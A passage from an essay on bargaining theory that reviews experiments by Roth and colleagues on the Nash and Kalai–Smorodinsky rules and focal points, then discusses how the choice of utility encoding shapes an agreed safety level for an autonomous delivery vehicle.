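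The table shows the average number of tickets player 1 received minus the average number player 2 received, as reported in Roth and Malouf (1982), *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*. It also shows the difference each rule predicts and the difference that would equalise the players' expected winnings.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Limit on player 2 | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Equal expected winnings | Result: own prize known | Result: both prizes known |
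|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 tickets | 0 | 25 | 0 | −1.3 | 1.9 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | None | 0 | 0 | 50 | −2.5 | 34.6 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 tickets | 0 | 25 | 50 | 2.5 | 21.6 |

Players who knew only their own prize divided the tickets almost equally, as the Nash rule predicts. When both knew the prizes were unequal, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. Without the limit, the average split was about 67 to 33, roughly two thirds of the way from equal tickets to equal expected winnings. Agreements also varied much more from pair to pair.

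The 21.6 in the last row is near the Kalai–Smorodinsky prediction, but that rule can't explain why the difference was only 2.5 among players who knew less. Both groups had the same possible divisions of tickets, and hence the same possible utility pairs, so any rule that depends only on those pairs and the disagreement point must predict the same outcome for both. The results therefore count against welfarism as a description of bargaining, as well as against scale invariance.

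### Equal shares of whatever is on the table

The results of the games with private prizes fit the Nash rule, but the players may have split the tickets equally simply because tickets were what they were dividing.

To separate these explanations, Roth and Malouf ran a second experiment, published in 1982, with 46 pairs and 184 games. The players divided chips that they could exchange for cash. In some games they shared 100 chips. In others, each chip for player 2 used up as much of the pool as two chips for player 1, so the numbers of chips x₁ and x₂ had to satisfy

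x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 150.

If utility is proportional to money over such small sums, the second kind of game differs from the first only in its units. Scale invariance then requires an agreement of 50 chips each in the first kind to become 75 and 37.5 in the second, a difference of 37.5. Players who knew only the value of their own chips violated scale invariance, because they still gave each player about the same number of chips in the second kind of game, with an average difference of between 2 and 7.

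In one group, both players knew that player 2's chips were worth three times as much as player 1's, and agreements moved towards equal money. Of 41 agreements that left no chips unclaimed, 37 fell between an equal division of the chips and an equal division of the cash, inclusive.

Most pairs accepted unequal gains when equal gains would have wasted tickets. In another lottery game, one player could hold up to 60 tickets and the other up to 30, and giving tickets to one player did not reduce the number available to the other. The egalitarian rule, which gives equal gains, would award 30 each and waste half of the tickets the first player could have held. Seventeen of 19 pairs agreed on 60 and 30. Roth and Malouf therefore describe players who knew only their own payoffs as maximising the smaller gain, counted in tickets or chips, without wasting anything. When both players knew the cash values,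 the average agreement in their experiments fell about halfway between an equal division of the tickets or chips and an equal division of the money.

### Why money matters and chips do not

Knowing both prizes also gives players more arguments to use. A player who knows that their own prize is $1.25 and their opponent's is $3.75 can demand extra tickets as compensation. Roth, Malouf and Murnighan (1980), in *Sociological versus strategic factors in bargaining*, tested whether these extra arguments could explain the results.

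The experimenters stated the lottery prizes in chips with a cash value. In some pairs, each player knew how many chips were in the other's prize but not what those chips were worth. These players could use every argument about money from the 1979 experiment, with "chips" in place of "dollars". If the available arguments determined the outcome, the player with fewer chips should have received more tickets.

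Instead, these pairs divided the tickets about equally, as did pairs who knew nothing about each other's prizes. The division moved towards equal expected winnings only when both players knew the cash values. Roth and Schoumaker (1982) report in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining* that the experimenters had expected the opposite.

In *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, Roth and Murnighan (1982) then varied whether each player knew the other's prize. One player's prize was $20 and the other's was $5, so equal expected winnings meant 20 tickets for the $20 player and 80 for the $5 player. The agreements depended mainly on whether the $5 player knew both prizes. Crawford re-examined the data in the 2013 lecture slides *Behavioural Economics*. In that analysis, agreements clustered around 50–50 when the $5 player knew only one prize, and moved more than halfway to equal expected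 winnings when that player knew both.

In some games only the $20 player knew both prizes, and both players knew this. The $20 player could reveal the larger prize but usually refused. Many $5 players wrote that they suspected unfair treatment, but most of them still settled for 50 tickets.

*Nash Bargaining* reports rates of disagreement from 8% to 33% of games. The rate was highest when only the $5 player knew both prizes and neither player could be sure what the other knew. The Nash rule cannot explain these failures because it always selects an efficient agreement.

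### What each side expects the other to accept

Crawford explains the results with an idea from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Suppose each player insists on a minimum number of tickets. If one insists on 50 of the 100 tickets, the other does best to insist on 50 too, since asking for more means no deal and asking for less gives tickets away. The same is true of 20 and 80, or any other division. The players have to settle on the same division, so they look for one that stands out to both of them, which economists call a focal point.

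On this account, equal money is the most prominent division when both players can work it out, followed by equal tickets and then equal chips. A $5 player who suspects that the opponent is hiding a large prize cannot justify a claim for 80 tickets without knowing the prize's size, so a 50–50 split of the tickets is the only division both players can identify. The $20 players' secrecy is also evidence against the simpler explanation that the subjects were just trying to be fair.

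Roth and Schoumaker tested the role of expectations directly. Their players had prizes of $40 and $10, so equal expected winnings again meant dividing the tickets 20 to 80. Each game had two stages. In the first, both players made a demand. If the demands totaled more than 100 tickets, each player chose in the second stage whether to repeat the demand or accept what the other had offered.

Suppose the $40 player demands 50 tickets and the $10 player demands 80. By giving way, the $10 player gets 50 tickets. Standing firm yields 80 tickets if the opponent gives way and none if the opponent also stands firm. If q is the chance that the opponent stands firm, the $10 player should repeat the demand when

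80(1 − q) > 50,

that is, when q is below 37.5%. The $40 player gets 20 tickets by giving way and could get 50 by standing firm, so that player's limit is 60%.

In John Harsanyi's account of the Nash solution, rational players both expect the player with the lower limit, here the $10 player, to give way. The player with the lower limit always makes the proposal with the smaller Nash product. Here the products are 80 × 20 = 1,600 for the $10 player's proposal and 50 × 50 = 2,500 for the other, so the players end up with 50 each. But the argument works only if the players form their beliefs about q from the game itself. A $10 player whose past opponents have always given way will estimate q at well below 37.5% and stand firm. An opponent who has seen that record will expect this and concede.

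In the experiment, thirty students, in three groups of ten, each played 25 games. Students in two of the groups played their first 15 games against a computer program, though they believed their opponents were people. One program accustomed its group to a 20–80 division and the other to 50–50. Students in the third group played each other from the start. In the last ten games, all the students faced members of their own group and could see a record of how each opponent had behaved in games 11 to 15.

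When these last games ended in agreement, the $40 player received an average of 27% of the tickets in the group trained on 20–80, 43% in the untrained group and 50% in the group trained on 50–50. These differences did not noticeably shrink over the ten games. The prizes, the rules and the players' knowledge of the prizes were the same in all three groups.

### Prediction and recommendation

A defender of the two rules can reply that they are recommendations, not predictions. An arbitrator may have good reason to ignore the size of the prizes even if the players would not. Nydegger and Owen accept the general point, remarking that subjects' behaviour in an experiment doesn't undermine the logic of an axiom. Nash's rule reads like a prediction, though Crawford thinks Nash left this unclear.

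This reply defends the rules only if the arbitrator has the right utilities. If a $5 player resents an opponent's larger expected winnings, the number of tickets no longer fully measures that player's utility. One could add the resentment to the utility function and apply the Nash rule again. Roth and Malouf object that if theorists may adjust utilities after seeing the agreement, no experiment could count against the theory. An arbitrator faces a similar difficulty, because someone has to measure the resentment before the bargaining starts.

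The focal-point explanation weakens the evidence that people regard equal money as the right outcome. The students in Roth and Schoumaker's experiment accepted very different divisions of the same tickets, depending on what they had learned to expect. An arbitrator who wanted to follow the parties' sense of fairness could not infer it from their agreements alone.

If parties to a safety requirement bargained like these students, the safety party and the road authority might equalise their gains in whatever measure the briefing papers used. The vehicle's caution setting would then depend, as it does under the egalitarian rule, on whether safety was expressed in failures or nines. Students dividing chips for a few cents are weak evidence about regulators. But in a live negotiation, even a switch from chips to cash might change the agreement, although it is only a change of unit under the Nash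 and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules.

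## Whether choosing an encoding is choosing a value

Under the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules, the outcome doesn't depend on the units in the briefing papers, such as chips or cash, but an arbitrator still has to choose a scale for the safety party's interest. For the delivery vehicle, the Nash rule gives about 51 failures per thousand missions if that scale is the logarithm of the probability of success, and 10 if it is the odds of success. Some people regard the choice of scale as a measurement that can be right or wrong, while others regard it as a decision about how much safety should count against usefulness.

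### From a ranking to a trade-off

The case for calling it a value choice has four steps.

1. A safety requirement alone, such as "the vehicle completes its mission without a collision", only ranks policies by how likely they are to meet it.
2. The two rules need more than a ranking. They need to know how the step from 90% to 99% reliability compares with the step from 99% to 99.9%.
3. Many encodings agree on the ranking but disagree about the steps, and switching between them moves the outcome towards one party.
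4. Whoever picks the encoding therefore decides how to trade one party's interest against the other's.

The third step is stronger than it looks, because the rules barely restrict the outcome until somebody fixes the encoding. If the safety party's normalised gain is t raised to the power α, choosing α can make the Nash rule select any setting between the two extremes. An official who has privately settled on t = 0.8 can get the Nash rule to select it by using α = 4, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule by using α = 7.2, and both encodings rank every policy correctly.

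The weak point is the move from the third step to the fourth. The old controller's failure rate also affects the outcome. If tests showed that it fails on 5% of missions instead of 10%, the agreed failure rate on the probability scale would fall from about 50 per thousand to about 26. The engineer who runs those tests influences the agreement without taking sides. The fourth step therefore also requires showing that no fact determines which encoding is right.

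### Threats in place of utilities

A defender of the two rules will answer that a party's choices among lotteries determine which encoding is correct. If a party cares only whether one mission succeeds, those choices show that its utility is the probability of success, up to the choice of unit and zero point. Measuring its utility in nines is a factual error about the party because it misdescribes which gambles the party would accept.

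Rubinstein, Safra and Thomson strengthened this reply in 1992 by defining the Nash solution without any utility numbers. *The Nash Solution*, a textbook chapter, explains their definition in terms of objections and counterobjections. Suppose the parties are considering an agreement x\*. One party objects by demanding x instead and threatening steps that would break off the talks with probability 1 − p. The threat is credible if that party prefers a chance p of x, and disagreement otherwise, to x\* for certain. The other party can counter if it would rather insist on x\*, at the same risk of breakdown, than accept x. The Nash solution is the agreement at which each party can counter every credible objection from the other.

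This test shows that nines are the wrong scale for a safety party that cares about a single mission. Bargaining in nines led to t = 0.629, with about 38 failures per thousand. Suppose the operator demands t = 0.5 and creates a 23% risk of breakdown. Its expected benefit is then 0.77 × 0.5 = 0.385, more than the 0.371 it has now, so the threat is credible. If the safety party holds out, it has a 77% chance of t = 0.629 and a 23% chance of keeping the old controller, for an expected 52 failures per thousand. It should concede, because conceding gives 50.5.

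At t = 0.5, no threat of this kind works. If the operator demands t = 0.25, its threat is credible only when the risk of breakdown is below one third, but the safety party prefers to hold out at any risk up to one half.

A short calculation links the definition to Nash's product. Give both parties a utility of zero at disagreement. Party i's threat is credible if p·uᵢ(x) > uᵢ(x\*), and party j can counter if p·uⱼ(x\*) ≥ uⱼ(x). Party i can therefore find a threat that j cannot counter whenever

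uᵢ(x\*)/uᵢ(x) < uⱼ(x)/uⱼ(x\*),

which means that x has a larger product of utilities than x\*. An agreement survives every objection exactly when no other agreement has a larger product. The chapter treats the product as a technical device and prefers the definition by objections because people can interpret it.

The chapter also uses fewer axioms than Nash did. Efficiency, symmetry and a version of contraction independence are enough. Scale invariance is unnecessary because the problem is stated in terms of physical agreements and preferences over lotteries, which have no unit or zero to change.

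### Ordinal after all

de Clippel draws a further conclusion from this. A preference over lotteries is a ranking, and any increasing function of expected utility represents it equally well. The safety party could describe its ranking of lotteries by their overall probability of success or by the number of nines in that probability. Both descriptions put the lotteries in the same order. A rule that takes the ranking itself as its input gives the same agreement under either description, so the Nash solution is ordinally invariant over von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. Expected utility is only a convenient way to calculate the answer, and de Clippel derives its use from his axioms instead of assuming it.

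This is consistent with Shapley's proof that two parties have no workable ordinal rule, which covers only rules whose sole input is the set of utility pairs. If a change of scale moves the agreements around inside the set but leaves the set itself the same, the input to such a rule does not change. A rule that takes the lotteries themselves as input can still pick the same lottery.

If this is right, the first three steps of the value argument are true but the fourth does not follow, because the party's preferences determine the encoding even though the requirement does not.

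### Parties without settled preferences

This reply works only if the party has such preferences, and many institutions may not. A regulator's position is often a compromise among its staff, and compromises can violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, considers an arbitrator who must give an indivisible item to one of two people. Both bargaining rules recommend a coin toss, so an arbitrator who follows them must strictly prefer the toss to giving the item to either person directly. No expected utility function can represent that preference, because the toss's expected utility is the average of the utilities of the two direct allocations, which cannot exceed both. A safety party that settled its internal disputes by either rule might therefore have no von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to report.

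Even a group with consistent preferences has to form them from those of its members. Suppose some residents care about completing one mission without an accident, and others about completing a hundred. Each kind of resident has a utility that runs from 0 for the old controller to 1 for the most cautious setting, and the group uses a weighted average of the two. With equal weights, the Nash rule gives t = 0.51 and 49 failures per thousand. If the second kind of resident gets nine tenths of the weight, it gives t = 0.87 and 14 failures per thousand. Lottery questions can establish each resident's utility but not how much weight each kind of resident should get.

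A written requirement such as "The vehicle shall not hit anything" also leaves the period unspecified, yet lengthening the period from one mission to a hundred cuts the agreed failure rate to about a fifth of its previous value. A hospital or a licence holder can say which period matters to it, but a committee writing the requirement for a mixed public has to decide whose preferences the requirement will represent.

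Some parties also care about more than pass or fail, and for them plain probability can be the wrong encoding. Suppose a failure at the fastest setting does five times as much damage as one at the most cautious setting, and damage per failure falls linearly in between. Residents who care about expected damage gain most from the first increases in caution, so their gain is a concave function of t. The Nash solution moves from t = 0.5 to t = 0.43, and the failure rate rises to 57 per thousand. An arbitrator who assumed that the residents cared only about the number of failures would misrepresent their preferences in a way that benefits them.

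The value argument therefore doesn't hold for a party with settled preferences about a well-defined event, but it does when somebody has to decide which event matters or how to combine different people's preferences. Many public safety requirements seem to involve such decisions.

### Does a gamble measure welfare?

Even if a party has the right kind of preferences, the utilities that represent them may not measure what an arbitrator ought to care about. This problem is part of a dispute about utilitarianism. John Harsanyi argued in 1955 that social welfare is a weighted sum of people's von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Amartya Sen objected in the 1970s that a function can represent someone's choices under risk without measuring that person's welfare, and John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The theorem behind these utilities is only about how a person ranks lotteries. Many functions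 represent that ranking, and the theorem does not identify any of them as the person's welfare.

The objection applies to bargaining. Two operators might earn the same profit at every caution setting and be equally well off with it, but one dislikes gambles, and its utility is the square root of its benefit. Against a safety party that cares about a single mission, the Nash rule gives this operator a third of the largest possible benefit and gives the other operator half. The vehicle fails on about 34 missions per thousand with the operator that dislikes gambles and about 50 with the other. The difference comes entirely from the operators' attitudes to risk.

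One reply is that the Nash solution does not need to measure welfare. In the definition by objections, bargaining strength comes from willingness to risk a breakdown, and the timid operator is less willing. This is a good reply if the rule is meant to predict or imitate an agreement.

Lottery preferences can make the encoding a matter of fact, but an arbitrator who wants to be fair still has to justify letting boldness in taking risks determine who gets more. Such an arbitrator might look for a direct measure of welfare instead. If that measure had a unit common to both parties, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules would ignore the unit, and the egalitarian rule would make better use of it.

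### The silver dollar and the Rolls-Royce

John Roemer objects more broadly to bargaining theory, arguing that utilities contain too little information to decide what is just. De Clippel illustrates the problem with several disputes. In one, two risk-neutral people can share up to $4. In another, the first person can get up to $16 and the second up to $4. In a third, they divide four apples and four bananas. With suitable preferences, all three disputes produce the same set of utility pairs, so the Nash rule must choose the same pair in each. It gives each person $2 in the first dispute, but an expected $8 and $2 in the second.

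Roemer's own example is more extreme. Two people may agree on any lottery over three outcomes: the first gets a silver dollar, the second gets a Rolls-Royce, or neither gets anything. Both are selfish and risk-neutral. Any efficient, symmetric and scale-invariant rule that depends only on their utilities must give each prize a probability of one half. Roemer expects them to agree on a much higher probability for the silver dollar.

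The same problem arises with the delivery vehicle. Suppose a failure scratches a bumper in one town and kills someone in another. If the safety party in each town wants to avoid failures and the probabilities are the same, both rules give t = 0.5 in both towns, because making each failure a million times worse changes only the unit of the safety party's utility.

de Clippel offers two replies. People may think of an altruistic first person, who would gladly give up a dollar so that someone else could have the car, but the model assumes selfish bargainers. And anyone who still rejects the even split can work out which axiom to give up. If the other axioms in his list are acceptable, the one to reject is contraction independence. He describes a rule that satisfies all the others and gives each party a weight that rises with the size of the other party's best prize. For the dollar and the car,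 it would almost always award the dollar.

Rachmilevitch defends scale invariance as a principle of justice. If utilities measure willingness to pay, one party's share should not depend on how intensely the other wants its own. Being able to pay less would then not reduce the safety a poor neighbourhood gets. On a related reading, a 30% chance that the operator later loses its business for unrelated reasons should not change today's agreement.

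Mariotti gives a different defence in *Fair Bargains*. He assumes that the parties' utilities can be meaningfully compared, but that the arbitrator doesn't know the right units. The arbitrator wants to avoid an outcome if another, with the parties' positions swapped, would be better for both. Mariotti proves that the Nash solution is the only scale-invariant solution that always passes this test.

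The test can be applied to the vehicle example, where bargaining in nines gave a safety party that cares about a single mission a gain of 0.629 on the probability scale and the operator a gain of 0.371. If the operator's full gain is really worth 1.3 times the safety party's, those gains become 0.629 and 0.482, while t = 0.5 gives the safety party 0.5 and the operator 0.65. Both the larger and the smaller gain are then higher at t = 0.5, although the operator is now the better-off party. On the correct encoding, the Nash solution never has this defect, whatever the units, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution sometimes does.

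Under Mariotti's result, an arbitrator does not need to know the units but still needs the right encoding. If the safety party's welfare rose with the number of nines, the same theorem would support t = 0.629.

Another way to answer Roemer is to change what the numbers mean. *The Probability to Reach an Agreement as a Foundation for Axiomatic Bargaining* (Bastianello and LiCalzi, 2019) describes a mediator who estimates the probability that each party will accept a proposal. If the parties decide independently, the probability that both accept is the product of their probabilities, so maximising a Nash product gives the best chance of a deal. The stakes can then matter, because the mediator may expect people to be more demanding over a thousand euros than over one. If the parties' decisions have the strongest possible positive dependence, the mediator should maximise the lower probability,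 which corresponds to the egalitarian rule. With the strongest negative dependence, the mediator should maximise the sum, which corresponds to the utilitarian rule.

Under this approach, the encoding and the choice of rule both become forecasts that the mediator can get wrong. But the approach assumes that the aim is to get a deal, and it rewards whoever seems harder to please. For example, if the mediator expects the operator to accept a proposal with probability 1 − t and the safety party to accept with probability t, it recommends t = 0.5. If it instead expects the safety party to accept with the higher probability √t, the recommendation falls to t = 1/3, and the safety party gets a less reliable vehicle.

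### Absolute and relative health gaps

Public health researchers have a similar dispute over how to measure inequality. Suppose annual deaths fall from 20 to 12 per thousand in a poor district and from 10 to 5 in a rich one.

| Measure of inequality | Before | After | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in death rates, per 1,000 | 10 | 7 | Falls |
| Ratio of death rates, poor to rich | 2.0 | 2.4 | Rises |
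| Ratio of survival rates, rich to poor | 1.010 | 1.007 | Falls |

Harper and colleagues (2010) argue in *Implicit Value Judgments in the Measurement of Health Inequalities* that choosing between absolute and relative measures involves a value judgement. All three rows of the table describe the same deaths, and a more accurate count would not show which row matters. The last two rows also resemble the two logarithms from the vehicle example. A ratio of death rates compares failures proportionally, as nines do, while a ratio of survival rates compares successes proportionally, as the logarithm of success does.

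The comparison with measuring inequality supports the value argument when a safety requirement belongs to the public. It fits a negotiation between two specific parties less well, because an arbitrator can sometimes find a party's encoding by asking that party which lotteries it prefers. Asking the poor district the same question would not give a statistician the right measure of inequality, because that measure describes a relation between the districts.

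In practice, a health ministry can publish both the difference and the ratio and leave readers to judge, whereas the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules need a single number from each party for each policy.

### Trade-off questions

The most direct remedy is for an arbitrator to ask the safety party to compare t = 0.5 for certain with a lottery between the most cautious setting and the old controller. The party would say what chance of the cautious setting makes the two options equally good. Someone who cares about a single mission should answer 50%. An answer of 15% would support using nines, but it would also mean treating a lottery with 85 failures per thousand missions as equal to a setting with about 50. Showing people these failure rates would help them notice when a familiar scale does not match what they want.

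The answers need to be fairly precise. If the encoding is a power function, changing the answer from 40% to 60% raises the outcome under the Nash rule from 44 to 58 failures per thousand.

Peitler also points out that people may care about the procedure as well as the outcome. Someone might mind a loss less after a public coin toss than after an official's decision, or enjoy a win more if the other person had a chance too. He suggests imagining that the draw takes place in secret, since answers to lottery questions will otherwise partly measure what people think of lotteries.

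The parties do not all have to maximise expected utility. Bastianello and LiCalzi describe work by Grant and Kajii on preferences that rank gambles between an agreement x and a breakdown by p·v(x), where p is the probability of agreement and v(x) is a single number for each agreement. The Nash rule can then use v as the utility. With more general preferences, a solution in the sense of Rubinstein and his co-authors may not exist, or there may be several. Hanany and Safra (2000), in *Existence and uniqueness of ordinal Nash outcomes*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for a solution to exist and be unique.

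Separately, each party has a reason to misreport its curve, because it benefits from a more convex one. Bastianello and LiCalzi trace this worry to Harsanyi, who thought it less serious in a society where people can judge one another's preferences from age, education or social position. Such cues seem unlikely to help when the party is a new regulator and the product is a new kind of vehicle.

### Fixing the scale early, or publishing several

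The parties could instead choose the encoding before anyone knows which policies will be available. Bastianello and LiCalzi suggest something similar for the bargaining rule, where two people could agree on how to combine acceptance probabilities before they know their alternatives or circumstances. The two people would translate a particular dispute into those probabilities later, and Bastianello and LiCalzi see that stage as the one open to manipulation.

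Fixing the encoding early would stop people from tailoring it to a particular frontier, but they would still know whom it favours. As long as no policy is worse than disagreement, a safety party does at least as well with nines as with probability, and at least as well with odds as with nines, whatever the frontier. To choose impartially, the parties would also have to be unsure whether they will be arguing for safety or for access. This might work for a body that sometimes argues for each, but not for a manufacturer and a residents' group.

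Publishing the outcome under several encodings at least shows how much the choice of encoding matters. For the vehicle, asking for ten missions without a failure instead of one lowers the agreed failure rate only from about 50 to 44 per thousand under the Nash rule, so the parties have little reason to argue about that change. But the list of encodings can also be manipulated. If the safety party cares only about a single mission, including odds and nines makes a settled question look uncertain and lets that party cite two outcomes that its preferences do not support.

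Publishing the preference that an encoding implies may be more useful. The official who used α = 4 to reach t = 0.8 has assumed that the safety party is indifferent between t = 0.5 for certain and a one-in-sixteen chance of the most cautious setting. The first option fails on about 50 missions per thousand and the second on 94. Most people could say whether they have that preference, even if they have no opinion about exponents.

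### What ranks leave to decide

Under a rank-based rule with two parties, the outcome depends on the menu of policies instead of the encoding. An arbitrator who limits how many policies each side can propose is therefore making a value choice about how much influence each side should have.

de Clippel describes another ordinal approach that works for two parties without a menu. Each party says how much of some reference good it would find exactly as good as each policy, and the arbitrator tries to make these amounts equal. Suppose the reference good is money. If the safety party values setting t at £30,000 × t and the operator values it at £60,000 × (1 − t), the amounts are equal at t = 2/3. If the reference good is hours of free maintenance, and the most cautious setting is worth 100 hours to the safety party while the fastest is worth 50 to the operator, they are equal at t = 1/3. Rescaling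 either party's utility changes neither answer, but someone has to choose between pounds and hours.

With three parties, the Shapley–Shubik rule needs no menu, reference good or agreed encoding. The parties still have to accept that the curvature of their utilities should not count, even when one of them has much less to gain from a larger share than the others. Accepting this is also a judgement about whose interests should give way, but the parties make it openly when they adopt the rule.
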